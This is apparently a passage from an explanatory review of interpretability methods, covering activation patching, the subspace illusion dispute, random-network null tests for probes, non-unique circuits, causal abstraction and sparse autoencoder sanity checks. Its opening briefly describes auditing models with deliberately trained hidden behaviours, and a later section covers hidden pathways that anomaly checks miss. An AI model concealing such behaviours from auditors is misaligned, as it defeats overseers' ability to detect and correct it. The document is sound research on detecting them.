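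Some model organisms are hard to interpret. *Diff Mining* (2026) mentions exercises in which teams searched for flaws that others had trained into a model, and some teams failed after tens of hours. The paper also proposes comparing the scores that two models give to possible next words on a fixed set of texts, and argues that this works better on mixed training data.

*AuditBench* (2026) varies the training method across 56 models, which have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on conversation transcripts, and tools that did well on one kind often did worse on another. Varying the training method seems the right way to test a tool, though all the behaviours still come from narrow fine-tuning, as the paper acknowledges.

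### Activation patching

Looking at activations doesn't show which of them affect a model's answer. To find out, researchers use activation patching, in which they replace some activations with values from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. It answers "Paris".
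2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". It answers "Rome".
3. Repeat the second run, but give one component the activations it had in the first.

If the answer in the third run moves towards "Paris", the component probably helps to recall the location. To measure how far it moves, researchers often use logits, the scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens. Let D be the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". The effect of the patch is then

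(D₃ − D₂)/(D₁ − D₂)

so if D is 4 in the first run, −4 in the second and 0 in the third, the patch has restored half of the difference.

The result depends on how researchers disrupt the original prompt. They can name another landmark, or they can add random noise to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower". An influential study from 2022 used noise and concluded that the early and middle layers of the model GPT-2 XL play a special role in recalling facts. Zhang and Nanda found that the measured effect in these layers peaked two to five times as high with noise as with another landmark. But on some arithmetic tasks the other method gave the sharper peak, so they don't conclude that noise always exaggerates the effect.

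But they did find signs that noise disrupts the model's normal workings. They gave GPT-2 small, another version of the model, sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Three attention heads, components that move information between words, help to pick the name. On normal sentences, these heads gave the correct name 58% of their attention on average. When the researchers swapped one name for the other, the heads worked as before, with the names' roles reversed. When the researchers added noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, with 26% on one and 21% on the other. The noise had therefore both removed information and changed how the heads behaved.

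The measure of success matters too. Two other heads in GPT-2 small make the correct name less likely. When Zhang and Nanda measured effects by the probability of that name, they missed one of them. The disrupted prompt had already lowered the probability to 0.03, so no patch could reduce it by more than 0.03. To count as detected, a head had to lie two standard deviations from the average effect, which for a harmful head meant an effect below

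0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027.

The head's effect was −0.022. The difference in logits has no lower limit, and measuring it revealed both heads. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend using logit differences, and replacing words instead of adding noise where possible.

Even values from normal runs can combine into an abnormal state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple case. Suppose a model's normal states are pairs of numbers within a distance of 1 from the origin. Both (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are normal. Copying the first number of (0.9, 0) into (0, 0.9) gives (0.9, 0.9), which is abnormal because it lies 1.27 from the origin. The model may never reach such a state by itself, so its response to one may not show how it usually works.

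### The subspace illusion

A concept may correspond to a direction in the activations rather than a whole component, so researchers also patch along single directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this kind of patching can seem to locate a concept in a component that the model doesn't use for it.

Two numbers are enough to see how. Suppose a component's state is (x, y). The number x is 1 for input A and −1 for input B, so it carries information about the input, but nothing later in the model depends on it. The output does depend on y, but y is 0 for both inputs. To patch from A into B along the sum of the two directions, a researcher gives B the same x + y as A and leaves B's x − y alone:

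x + y = 1
x − y = −1

The solution is x = 0, y = 1. The patch has switched on y, which neither input does.

| What the researcher copies from A into B | New state of B | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| x | (1, 0) | 0 |
| y | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction x + y | (0, 1) | 1 |

Copying the whole state has no effect, so this component cannot be how the model normally tells A and B apart. But if raising y happens to push the output towards the answer for A, the researcher seems to have found where the model stores the difference between them.

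In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier to extract a kind of distance from the activations of small models that process brackets. Removing the directions the classifier used did less damage than removing the same number of random ones, so the activations contained the distance information, but the models hardly relied on it.

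GPT-2 small has plenty of room for such directions. Each of its MLP layers (blocks that process each token separately) computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions, or three-quarters, therefore have no effect on the model's later computations.

Makelov and colleagues tested the task with John and Mary using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired change in the answer. They looked for the signal that encodes which name came first. One search was in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another was in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table gives the share of the correct name's lead that each patch removed. At 100%, the two names would be level on average.

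| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that point | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. Patching the whole layer even helped the correct name slightly. They could also find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, where they had to estimate which part cannot affect the output, removing it made little difference. They concluded that DAS had found the real signal in the residual stream and an illusion in the MLP layer.

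### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had helped invent DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that the directions in which a model's activations vary will rarely match the directions that affect its output, and that a good method should be able to discover such facts about a network.

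Their main technical objection concerns a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an illustration. It turns an input *x* into three numbers (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is *x*. The third number appears to carry the signal. Wu and colleagues patched its value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, which changed the output from 1 to 5. When they removed the disconnected part of this direction and patched again, the output rose only to 1.8, or 20% of the effect. The test therefore rejected a direction that its inventors considered genuine.

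This result depends on how they scaled the direction. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and they did not rescale it, although patching along a direction normally requires a vector of length one. After rescaling, the patched state is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the whole effect survives. But it also survives for the illusory direction, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction, and both directions reduce to that one once the disconnected part is removed. The test therefore cannot distinguish them in this network, however the directions are scaled. It has more power in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions remain.

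Wu and colleagues also argued that the MLP result was too weak to need explaining. Patching along the learned direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpreted as a failure to find anything. The logit measure can show a large effect even when the model's answer doesn't change. For example, if a model gives one of two names a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the patch halves that name's lead, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that removes nearly half of the lead matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

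The reply is most convincing about another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made a larger model give the wrong location for a landmark. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. With so little to fit, DAS could probably find a direction that produced the intended answer almost anywhere in the model. The experiment with names doesn't have this weakness, because they tested its direction on new names and sentences.

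A deeper disagreement is about what counts as a real part of a mechanism. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that, in the toy network, rotating the coordinates can make the illusory direction look like the genuine one. One could also say that a component contains two signals that normally cancel, and that the patch reveals one by leaving out the other. They find such cancellation implausible in real models because it would have to happen in nearly every MLP layer between two components that share a signal. I think they are right about the MLP layer in GPT-2. Researchers can influence the answer by patching along the direction, but the result for the whole layer suggests that the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce its answer.

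### Why learned directions can beat the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, generalised the problem by proving that if researchers split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts shift the output in the opposite direction. In the two-number example, patching along x + y has an effect of 1 and patching along x − y has an effect of −1, which add up to zero.

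The size of the excess depends on the angle θ between the direction in which the state changes and the direction that affects the output. If all the examples share one output direction, the largest effect of a single direction, as a multiple of the whole, is approximately

½(1 + 1/cos θ).

This gives 1.5 at 60 degrees and about 3.4 at 80 degrees. As the angle approaches 90 degrees, the effect of the whole shrinks to zero, but a single direction can still have an effect. Makelov and colleagues described this illusion.

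Standard DAS training rewards larger effects, so it tends to find these directions. In six small models tested on a movie-review task, the directions it learned just before the output had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of patching the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal, to matching the whole state's effect. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine had a larger effect than the whole state, at 140.7% compared with 123.6%. This doesn't make it an illusion, but a larger effect is not by itself better evidence. Researchers can check for the problem by patching the whole state at the same point, which requires no training.

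It is harder to tell whether a patch works through the model's usual mechanism. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags patched activations that lie unusually far from normal ones and have a substantial effect. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether such distances are informative by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test sentences, but some patches could activate them. Switching the pathways off showed which patches depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance, because patches that worked through a hidden pathway tended to lie closer to normal activations than patches that did not.

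When DAS trained on the modified models, it usually used the pathways. For the three kinds of pathway that drove individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on them. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches relied heavily on such abnormal activity. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carried the main signal in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task looked suspicious.

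The low figure for standard patches is somewhat reassuring, but only about pathways that the check can detect. In the modified models, the check caught 80 to 94% of cases in which individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% of cases in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

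## Can standard methods find meaning in a network that has learned nothing?

A random network has the same architecture as a trained one, but its weights are random numbers, so it has learned nothing. Researchers use such networks for null tests, much as brain researchers used the dead salmon. They apply a method to both networks, and if it finds as much in the random one, its findings do not come from anything the trained network learned. Several widely used methods have produced convincing explanations of random networks.

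### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that matter most to a network's decision. One way to make such a map is to calculate, for each pixel, how much the network's output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate this with a model so small that it only computes

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are two pixels. The map for this model is (w₁, w₂). If training has produced the weights (3, 0), only the first pixel matters. If a researcher replaces these weights with random ones, say (−1, 2), the second pixel matters more and the map should change. A map that stays the same cannot show what the model learned.

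Adebayo and colleagues applied this test to image classifiers. They randomized all the weights at once, one layer after another, or a single layer while keeping the rest. Some maps hardly changed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods that failed. Guided backpropagation traces the output back through the layers, discarding negative contributions. A map that follows the outlines of objects can pass for an explanation, but an edge detector can outline a bird without using the network.

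Later work showed that the result of this test depends on its setup. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods using unmodified gradients do react to randomization, but that the outcome varies with how researchers draw the random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result also depends on the images. In a photograph of a single object, a trained network's saliency map may highlight the same pixels as an edge detector. The researchers therefore combined two objects in each image and trained one network to recognise the first and another the second. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps for a random network looked different.

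Guided backpropagation's maps therefore depend at least partly on what a network has learned. But someone looking at the map of an ordinary photograph still cannot tell whether the map reflects the network or just the photograph. Researchers still use the original test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), where randomizing the weights changed the maps considerably.

### How a random network passes on information

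A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. To look for sentiment, for instance, they run many film reviews through a language model, save the activations, and train the probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They then test it on reviews it has not seen. A linear probe, the most common kind, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

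If the probe does better than guessing, the activations contain information about sentiment. It is tempting to conclude that the model has learned to recognise sentiment, but a random network's activations contain this information too. Suppose that a random network gives each word a random list of 768 numbers, scaled to length one, and that a researcher averages the lists for a 20-word sentence. The overlap of a list with itself is 1. The overlap of two different lists is close to zero, give or take 1/√768, or about 0.036. Now suppose that a probe calculates

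overlap with "great" − overlap with "awful".

If the sentence contains "great" once but not "awful", "great" contributes 1/20 = 0.05 to the result. The other 19 words together contribute a random amount, typically 0.011, so the probe can detect "great" quite reliably. The network has only kept the words distinguishable, and the probe has learned from the labelled reviews which words are positive.

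A probe that beats guessing on a random network is therefore detecting a real property of the text. The artifact arises when a researcher attributes the probe's success to the network's training.

### A p-value from random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The researchers train a probe on the trained model and another on each of *B* random networks. The p-value is

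p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1).

If three of 100 random networks match or beat the trained model, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The formula counts the trained model as one of *B* + 1 networks. If training had made no difference, the model would be equally likely to have any rank, so it would come first with probability 1/(*B* + 1).

They used 100 random networks in each of three experiments. The first two examined BERT, and the third examined Pythia-160M, a small open model.

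| What the probe predicted | What was random | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | The whole model | None |
| Each word's part of speech | The whole model | Middle layers |
| The latitude and longitude of a named place | Everything after the word embeddings | Last layers |

In the sentiment experiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. But at the usual threshold of 0.05, a layer fails the test if at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained model at that layer. Failing is only weak evidence that BERT does not represent sentiment. The words in a review may already indicate its sentiment so well that training can add little, and the trained model's advantage did grow towards the later layers.

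The part-of-speech result is similar. Many English words nearly always belong to the same part of speech, so a probe can often give the right answer just by recognising the word. The researchers warn that the layers that failed the test still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it comes in with the words and survives the random layers. The test measures how much the trained model adds. If, to use invented numbers, a probe scores 90% on a trained model, 85% on a random one and 20% by guessing, the trained model's gain is 70 points over guessing but only 5 over the random model.

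For the place names, the researchers kept Pythia's trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or parts of words at the start of the calculation. They measured the probe by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it accounts for. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, so they already contained a rough map of the world. R² fell to about 0.38 after the embeddings passed through random layers. The trained model's last layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks, which makes chance an implausible explanation. But the random networks' embeddings contained learned information, so the test showed only that the later layers also contributed to the map.

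### How many random networks are enough

The number of random networks limits how small p can be. With 20 of them, it cannot fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, even if the trained model beats them all by a wide margin. That is just enough for a single test at the 5% level. But BERT has 12 layers, and testing each one creates the same look-elsewhere effect as testing thousands of voxels in a salmon. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to

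0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042 = 1/240

so researchers need *B* + 1 ≥ 240, or at least 239 random networks. With 100, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, and no layer could pass the corrected test however well it did.

This does not affect the sentiment result, since a stricter threshold could not have made any layer pass. It hardly matters for place names either, because a lead of 25 standard deviations would survive any reasonable correction if the researchers based the p-value on the size of the lead. The result for parts of speech is less secure. One remedy is to compare the trained model's best layer with the best layer of each random network. This takes only one test, so 20 random networks are enough, but it shows only that some layer contains more than chance would explain.

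### What the test can establish

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting such artifacts "a low bar" and lists several alternatives to a fully random network. Each preserves a different aspect of the trained model, so researchers can use each to answer a different question.

| Comparison | What it keeps | What a higher score for the trained model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random network | The architecture and the text | Training made the property easier to read |
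| Random layers after trained embeddings | Also the embeddings | The later layers added something |
| Partly trained model | What the model learned early | Later training added something |
| Shuffled labels | The model's real activations | The activations are related to the property |

Some comparisons are useless for some methods. For example, randomly rotating the activations, another option on the list, mixes the neurons but preserves all distances and angles. This is a good test of a claim about a single neuron, but a linear probe can learn rotated weights, so it would score the same as before.

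Passing any of these tests shows only that the trained model differs from the comparison, which is much less than researchers usually want to claim. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, as happened with the distances in models that process brackets. A trained model can also do worse than a random one because of general changes in its activations that have little to do with the property. These tests are still worth running, because a claim that fails them has no support beyond what the text and the architecture provide. They don't require training another language model, and researchers can get some of the comparisons from activations they have already saved.

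### Circuits

Many researchers want to know which parts of a network produce a behaviour and what each part does. They call such a set of parts a circuit. To test a proposed circuit, they remove the rest of the network and check whether the behaviour remains.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether this test leads to a single answer. They trained networks small enough to check a huge number of possible circuits. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to describe each neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", and found an average of 535.8 consistent descriptions per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

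A simpler neuron shows where many of these descriptions come from. Suppose its activation is the sum of two inputs, A and B, each of which is 0 or 1, so the activation is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who wants to read it as true or false has to choose a boundary. With a boundary of 0.5, the neuron is true if A or B is 1, and with a boundary of 1.5, it is true only if both are. The activations do not favour either boundary. The same happened in another of their networks, where one neuron counted as "not both" with a boundary just below zero and as "neither" with a boundary of 0.32.

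The totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. In that second network, two of the formulas that fitted differ only because one labels a neuron "A or B" and the other labels the same neuron "neither A nor B", so each value determines the other. But other explanations placed the same step in different neurons, and they predict different results from changing one of those neurons.

The median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These networks are tiny compared with a large language model, in which nobody can check every possible circuit.

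Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations even in random networks that happened to compute a logic gate. This differs from the salmon case because the circuits described something the networks really did. The result shows only that training is not the reason there are several explanations.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. For the task with John and Mary, the algorithm might have two steps:

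1. Note whether the giver was named first or second.
2. Answer with the other name.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if a map connects the network's states to the algorithm's so that changing a state in one has the same effect as changing the corresponding state in the other. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) regard causal abstraction as a theoretical foundation for explaining networks in terms of simpler algorithms.

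To test this, a researcher takes two sentences. In the first, John is named first and gives the book, so the answer is "Mary". In the other, the giver is named second. If the algorithm runs on the first sentence but uses the result of step 1 from the other, it outputs "John". The researcher makes the matching change in the network by patching and checks whether the network also outputs "John". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

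The researcher needs an alignment map, φ, to find the part of the network's state that corresponds to step 1. The map rewrites the state in new coordinates, the researcher swaps some of them, and the map's inverse converts the result back:

new state = φ⁻¹(swapped part from the second sentence, rest from the first).

Distributed alignment search, the method behind the dispute about the subspace illusion, normally uses a rotation for φ, but the definition of causal abstraction allows φ to be more complex.

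In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried more flexible maps, which were small neural networks. In Pythia models with random weights, these maps reached near-perfect accuracy on the names task, although random networks cannot do the task. They also worked, somewhat less well, on two small trained models that never learned it. In the largest model tested, the most flexible map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. A linear map came close to perfect only once training was complete.

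The flexible map can succeed because it does the computation itself. A random network's states differ from sentence to sentence, so φ can compute the giver from the network's state and store the result in the coordinates that the researcher will swap. After the swap, φ⁻¹ only has to find a state for which the random network happens to output "John", so the network contributes little more than a way to turn states into names.

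Sutter and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible map can align any algorithm for a task with any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be counted, as sentences can.
2. No layer loses information about the input.
3. Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
4. The network's layout has room for the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

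The theorem's fifth assumption rules out most random networks, so the evidence that the method works on them comes from the experiments, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the theorem as a proof about random networks in general. The theorem is just as damaging in a different way, because it shows that when two different algorithms solve the same task, a flexible enough map can find either one in a network that solves it. A perfect score therefore does not distinguish between the two algorithms.

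The proof guarantees only that such a map exists, not that it will work on new examples. The maps had low accuracy when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that had not appeared in the training sentences. Testing on new names is therefore a good safeguard. Testing on new sentences with the same names is a weaker one, because many of the maps passed that test.

Limiting φ to linear maps also helps, but Sutter and colleagues could not justify this limit in general. Some information in neural networks may not be stored linearly, and a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes using linguistic theory to restrict which maps are allowed. That would make the choice of map less arbitrary if researchers fixed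 the restrictions before seeing which map scored best.

### Several explanations for the same data

Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if enough data of a given kind would single it out. The source of BICEP2's signal was not identifiable from data at a single frequency. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many questions about neural networks have the same problem.

Its simplest example is a network with one input, which is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Either neuron is enough to produce the behaviour when the other is switched off. Three circuits therefore fit perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, because A and B are equally small.

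A different experiment does settle it. Set the input to 0, force one neuron to 1, and look at the output.

| | Output with A forced to 1 | Output with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of "A alone" | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction of "B alone" | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction of "both" | 1 | 1 |
| The network | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both neurons predicts both results. Comparing the circuits with random networks could not have replaced this experiment, because all three circuits reproduce the behaviour perfectly and would outperform a random network by the same margin.

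In this example, the researcher knows which neurons to force. A large network may have many alternative pathways, some active only for certain inputs, and nobody yet has a general way to find the experiments that distinguish them. The researchers recommend reporting every explanation that still fits the evidence instead of picking one.

Méloux and colleagues point out that a unique explanation may not always be necessary. Physicists can use either of two formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Any circuit that predicts a model's answers well may be enough for someone who only wants to predict them.

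The comparison with physics fails when the explanations make different predictions, as they do in the table. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a harmful output and believes that A alone produces it. The engineer will remove A, but B will keep producing the output. Similarly, researchers have sometimes removed a seemingly important component from a real language model and found that the behaviour hardly changed, because other components made up for the loss.

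## Do sparse autoencoders reveal a model's concepts or impose their own?

Before researchers can describe a circuit, they have to choose its parts. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of single neurons. SAEs are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each direction, called a feature, stands for one concept that the model uses. But an SAE produces a dictionary from any data, and it can get good scores even on a model that has learned nothing. The way researchers read neurons may also have made them look more mixed than they are.

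### Superposition

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, recalls the most famous mixed neuron, one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for such neurons was the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular combination of many neurons.

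A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. The price is some interference between features. Suppose two neurons have to represent three features, with the directions

f₁ = (1, 0)
f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A feature's reading is the sum of each activation times the matching number in the feature's direction, with negative totals set to zero. If only f₁ is active, the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which give the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. If f₁ and f₂ are both active, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and each of the two features reads as 0.5, half its true strength. If all three are active, they cancel out and all read as zero. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. In this example, the first neuron responds to all three features, so it looks mixed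 to anyone who studies it alone.

### How an autoencoder learns its dictionary

Researchers train an SAE to recover such directions from the activations alone. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard version, which approximates a list of activations *x* by

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b

where the *d*s are the directions in the dictionary, the *z*s measure how active each feature is, and *b* is a constant. One part of the SAE, the encoder, calculates the *z*s from *x*. The other part, the decoder, contains the dictionary. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the dictionary had 73,728 directions for 2,304 activations.

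Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features and so drives most of the *z*s to zero. The number λ sets the balance between them.

Neither term refers to concepts, or to what the model does with its activations. Researchers hope that the description with the lowest loss will use the model's own features, but the penalty can favour other descriptions. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions *u* and *v*, each of length one, and always occur together, each with strength 1. An SAE with a separate feature for each concept has a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with one merged feature, (u + v)/√2, produces the same reconstruction with an activity of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the merged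 feature, even if later layers of the model use the two concepts separately.

The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If a concept has strength *a*, the activation *z* that minimises (a − z)² + λz is a − λ/2, and a concept weaker than λ/2 disappears. Newer designs limit the number of active features instead of penalising their strength. TopK keeps the *k* most active features for each token, and BatchTopK keeps the most active ones across a batch of tokens.

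Early SAEs found features for DNA sequences and legal language in small models, and researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI later applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The reconstructions lost a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting an SAE's reconstruction at a single layer usually made a language model as poor at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda commented in the discussion that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality".

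### Interpretability scores for random networks

Tens of thousands of features are too many to read by hand, so researchers use a language model. The model receives passages that activate a feature and writes a description of what they have in common. It then receives new passages with some tokens marked and uses only the description to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. Its score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

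In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked this score with random networks. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and trained SAEs on several versions of each.

| Version of the model | What remains of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Trained | Everything |
| Randomized | Only the average and spread of each set of weights |
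| Randomized except for the embeddings | The same, plus the trained word embeddings |
| Untrained | Nothing: these are the original starting weights |
| Noise control | The weights, but each occurrence of a word gets new random numbers |

In the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the noise control scored close to chance. The SAEs' accuracy in reconstructing activations also did not clearly separate trained from random models.

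The noise control suggests why, because it was the only version in which a word had no consistent representation. In a random network, each word still has a consistent representation, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on "Paris", for example. The description "the word Paris" then predicts the feature's activity almost perfectly, but as with probes on random networks, the score reflects the text rather than the network's training.

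A short calculation shows how sparse structure can survive random weights. If the input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix *W*, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few *z*s are active. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, and in some small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random layers made their input look even sparser. The researchers leave open whether random networks mainly preserve the sparseness of language or add to it.

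They did find a difference between the features of trained and random models. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of zero, and one equally active on eight has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so their features remained active on only one or a few tokens.

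In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. This fits an earlier Anthropic study, in which the scores clearly separated trained from random versions of a one-layer model. A researcher who validated the score on a small model might therefore trust it too much on a large one.

### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They gave the SAEs the right dictionary size and number of active features. To measure success, they looked for the direction in the learned dictionary most similar to each known feature.

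| Design | Found when all features were equally common | Found when frequencies varied |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

In the first setting, BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features but still accounted for about 67% of the variance in the data. An SAE can account for this much variance with the wrong dictionary because it has so many directions to choose from. In 100 dimensions, a randomly chosen direction accounts for about 1% of the squared length of a typical data point. The best match among 3,200 unrelated directions accounts for about 12%, and the SAE can combine 20 directions. This is similar to selecting the noise images that best matched Einstein's portrait.

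The second setting is more realistic, since some concepts are far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, and the features they found were almost all common ones. The low percentages make this result look worse than it is. The frequencies ranged over 4.3 powers of ten, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common fraction *s* of the features accounts for roughly

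1 − 10^(−4.3s)

of all activity. The most common 8% account for about 55%, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. The features TopK missed were therefore so rare that they hardly affected the data. The rarest occurred about once in 300,000 data points.

Rare features may still matter most. A safety researcher may be looking for a behaviour that a model shows only in unusual circumstances, and an SAE could explain nearly all of the variance without a feature for it. The three designs' failure on equally common features is more damaging to them, because rarity cannot explain it. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on the number of active features for each data point leaves less room for alternative descriptions.

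### Partly random autoencoders

In their tests on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, and others with one component fixed at random values. In the "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move during training, but its overlap with its random starting direction had to stay at or above 0.8.

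They compared the versions on several tests. In the probing test, a researcher picks the single feature whose activity best separates texts that have some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts that don't, and uses it to classify other texts. Random guessing would score 0.5. In the editing test, the researcher swaps feature values between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". The swap should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

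| BatchTopK version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's summary, random baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen directions and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen ones, and no single baseline did that well on both.

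The editing score also has a high baseline. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because it changes none of the intended facts but leaves all the others alone. One of the frozen SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on another model, Llama 3 8B, explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained one. On Gemma, editing with the frozen directions was therefore only slightly better than making no edit.

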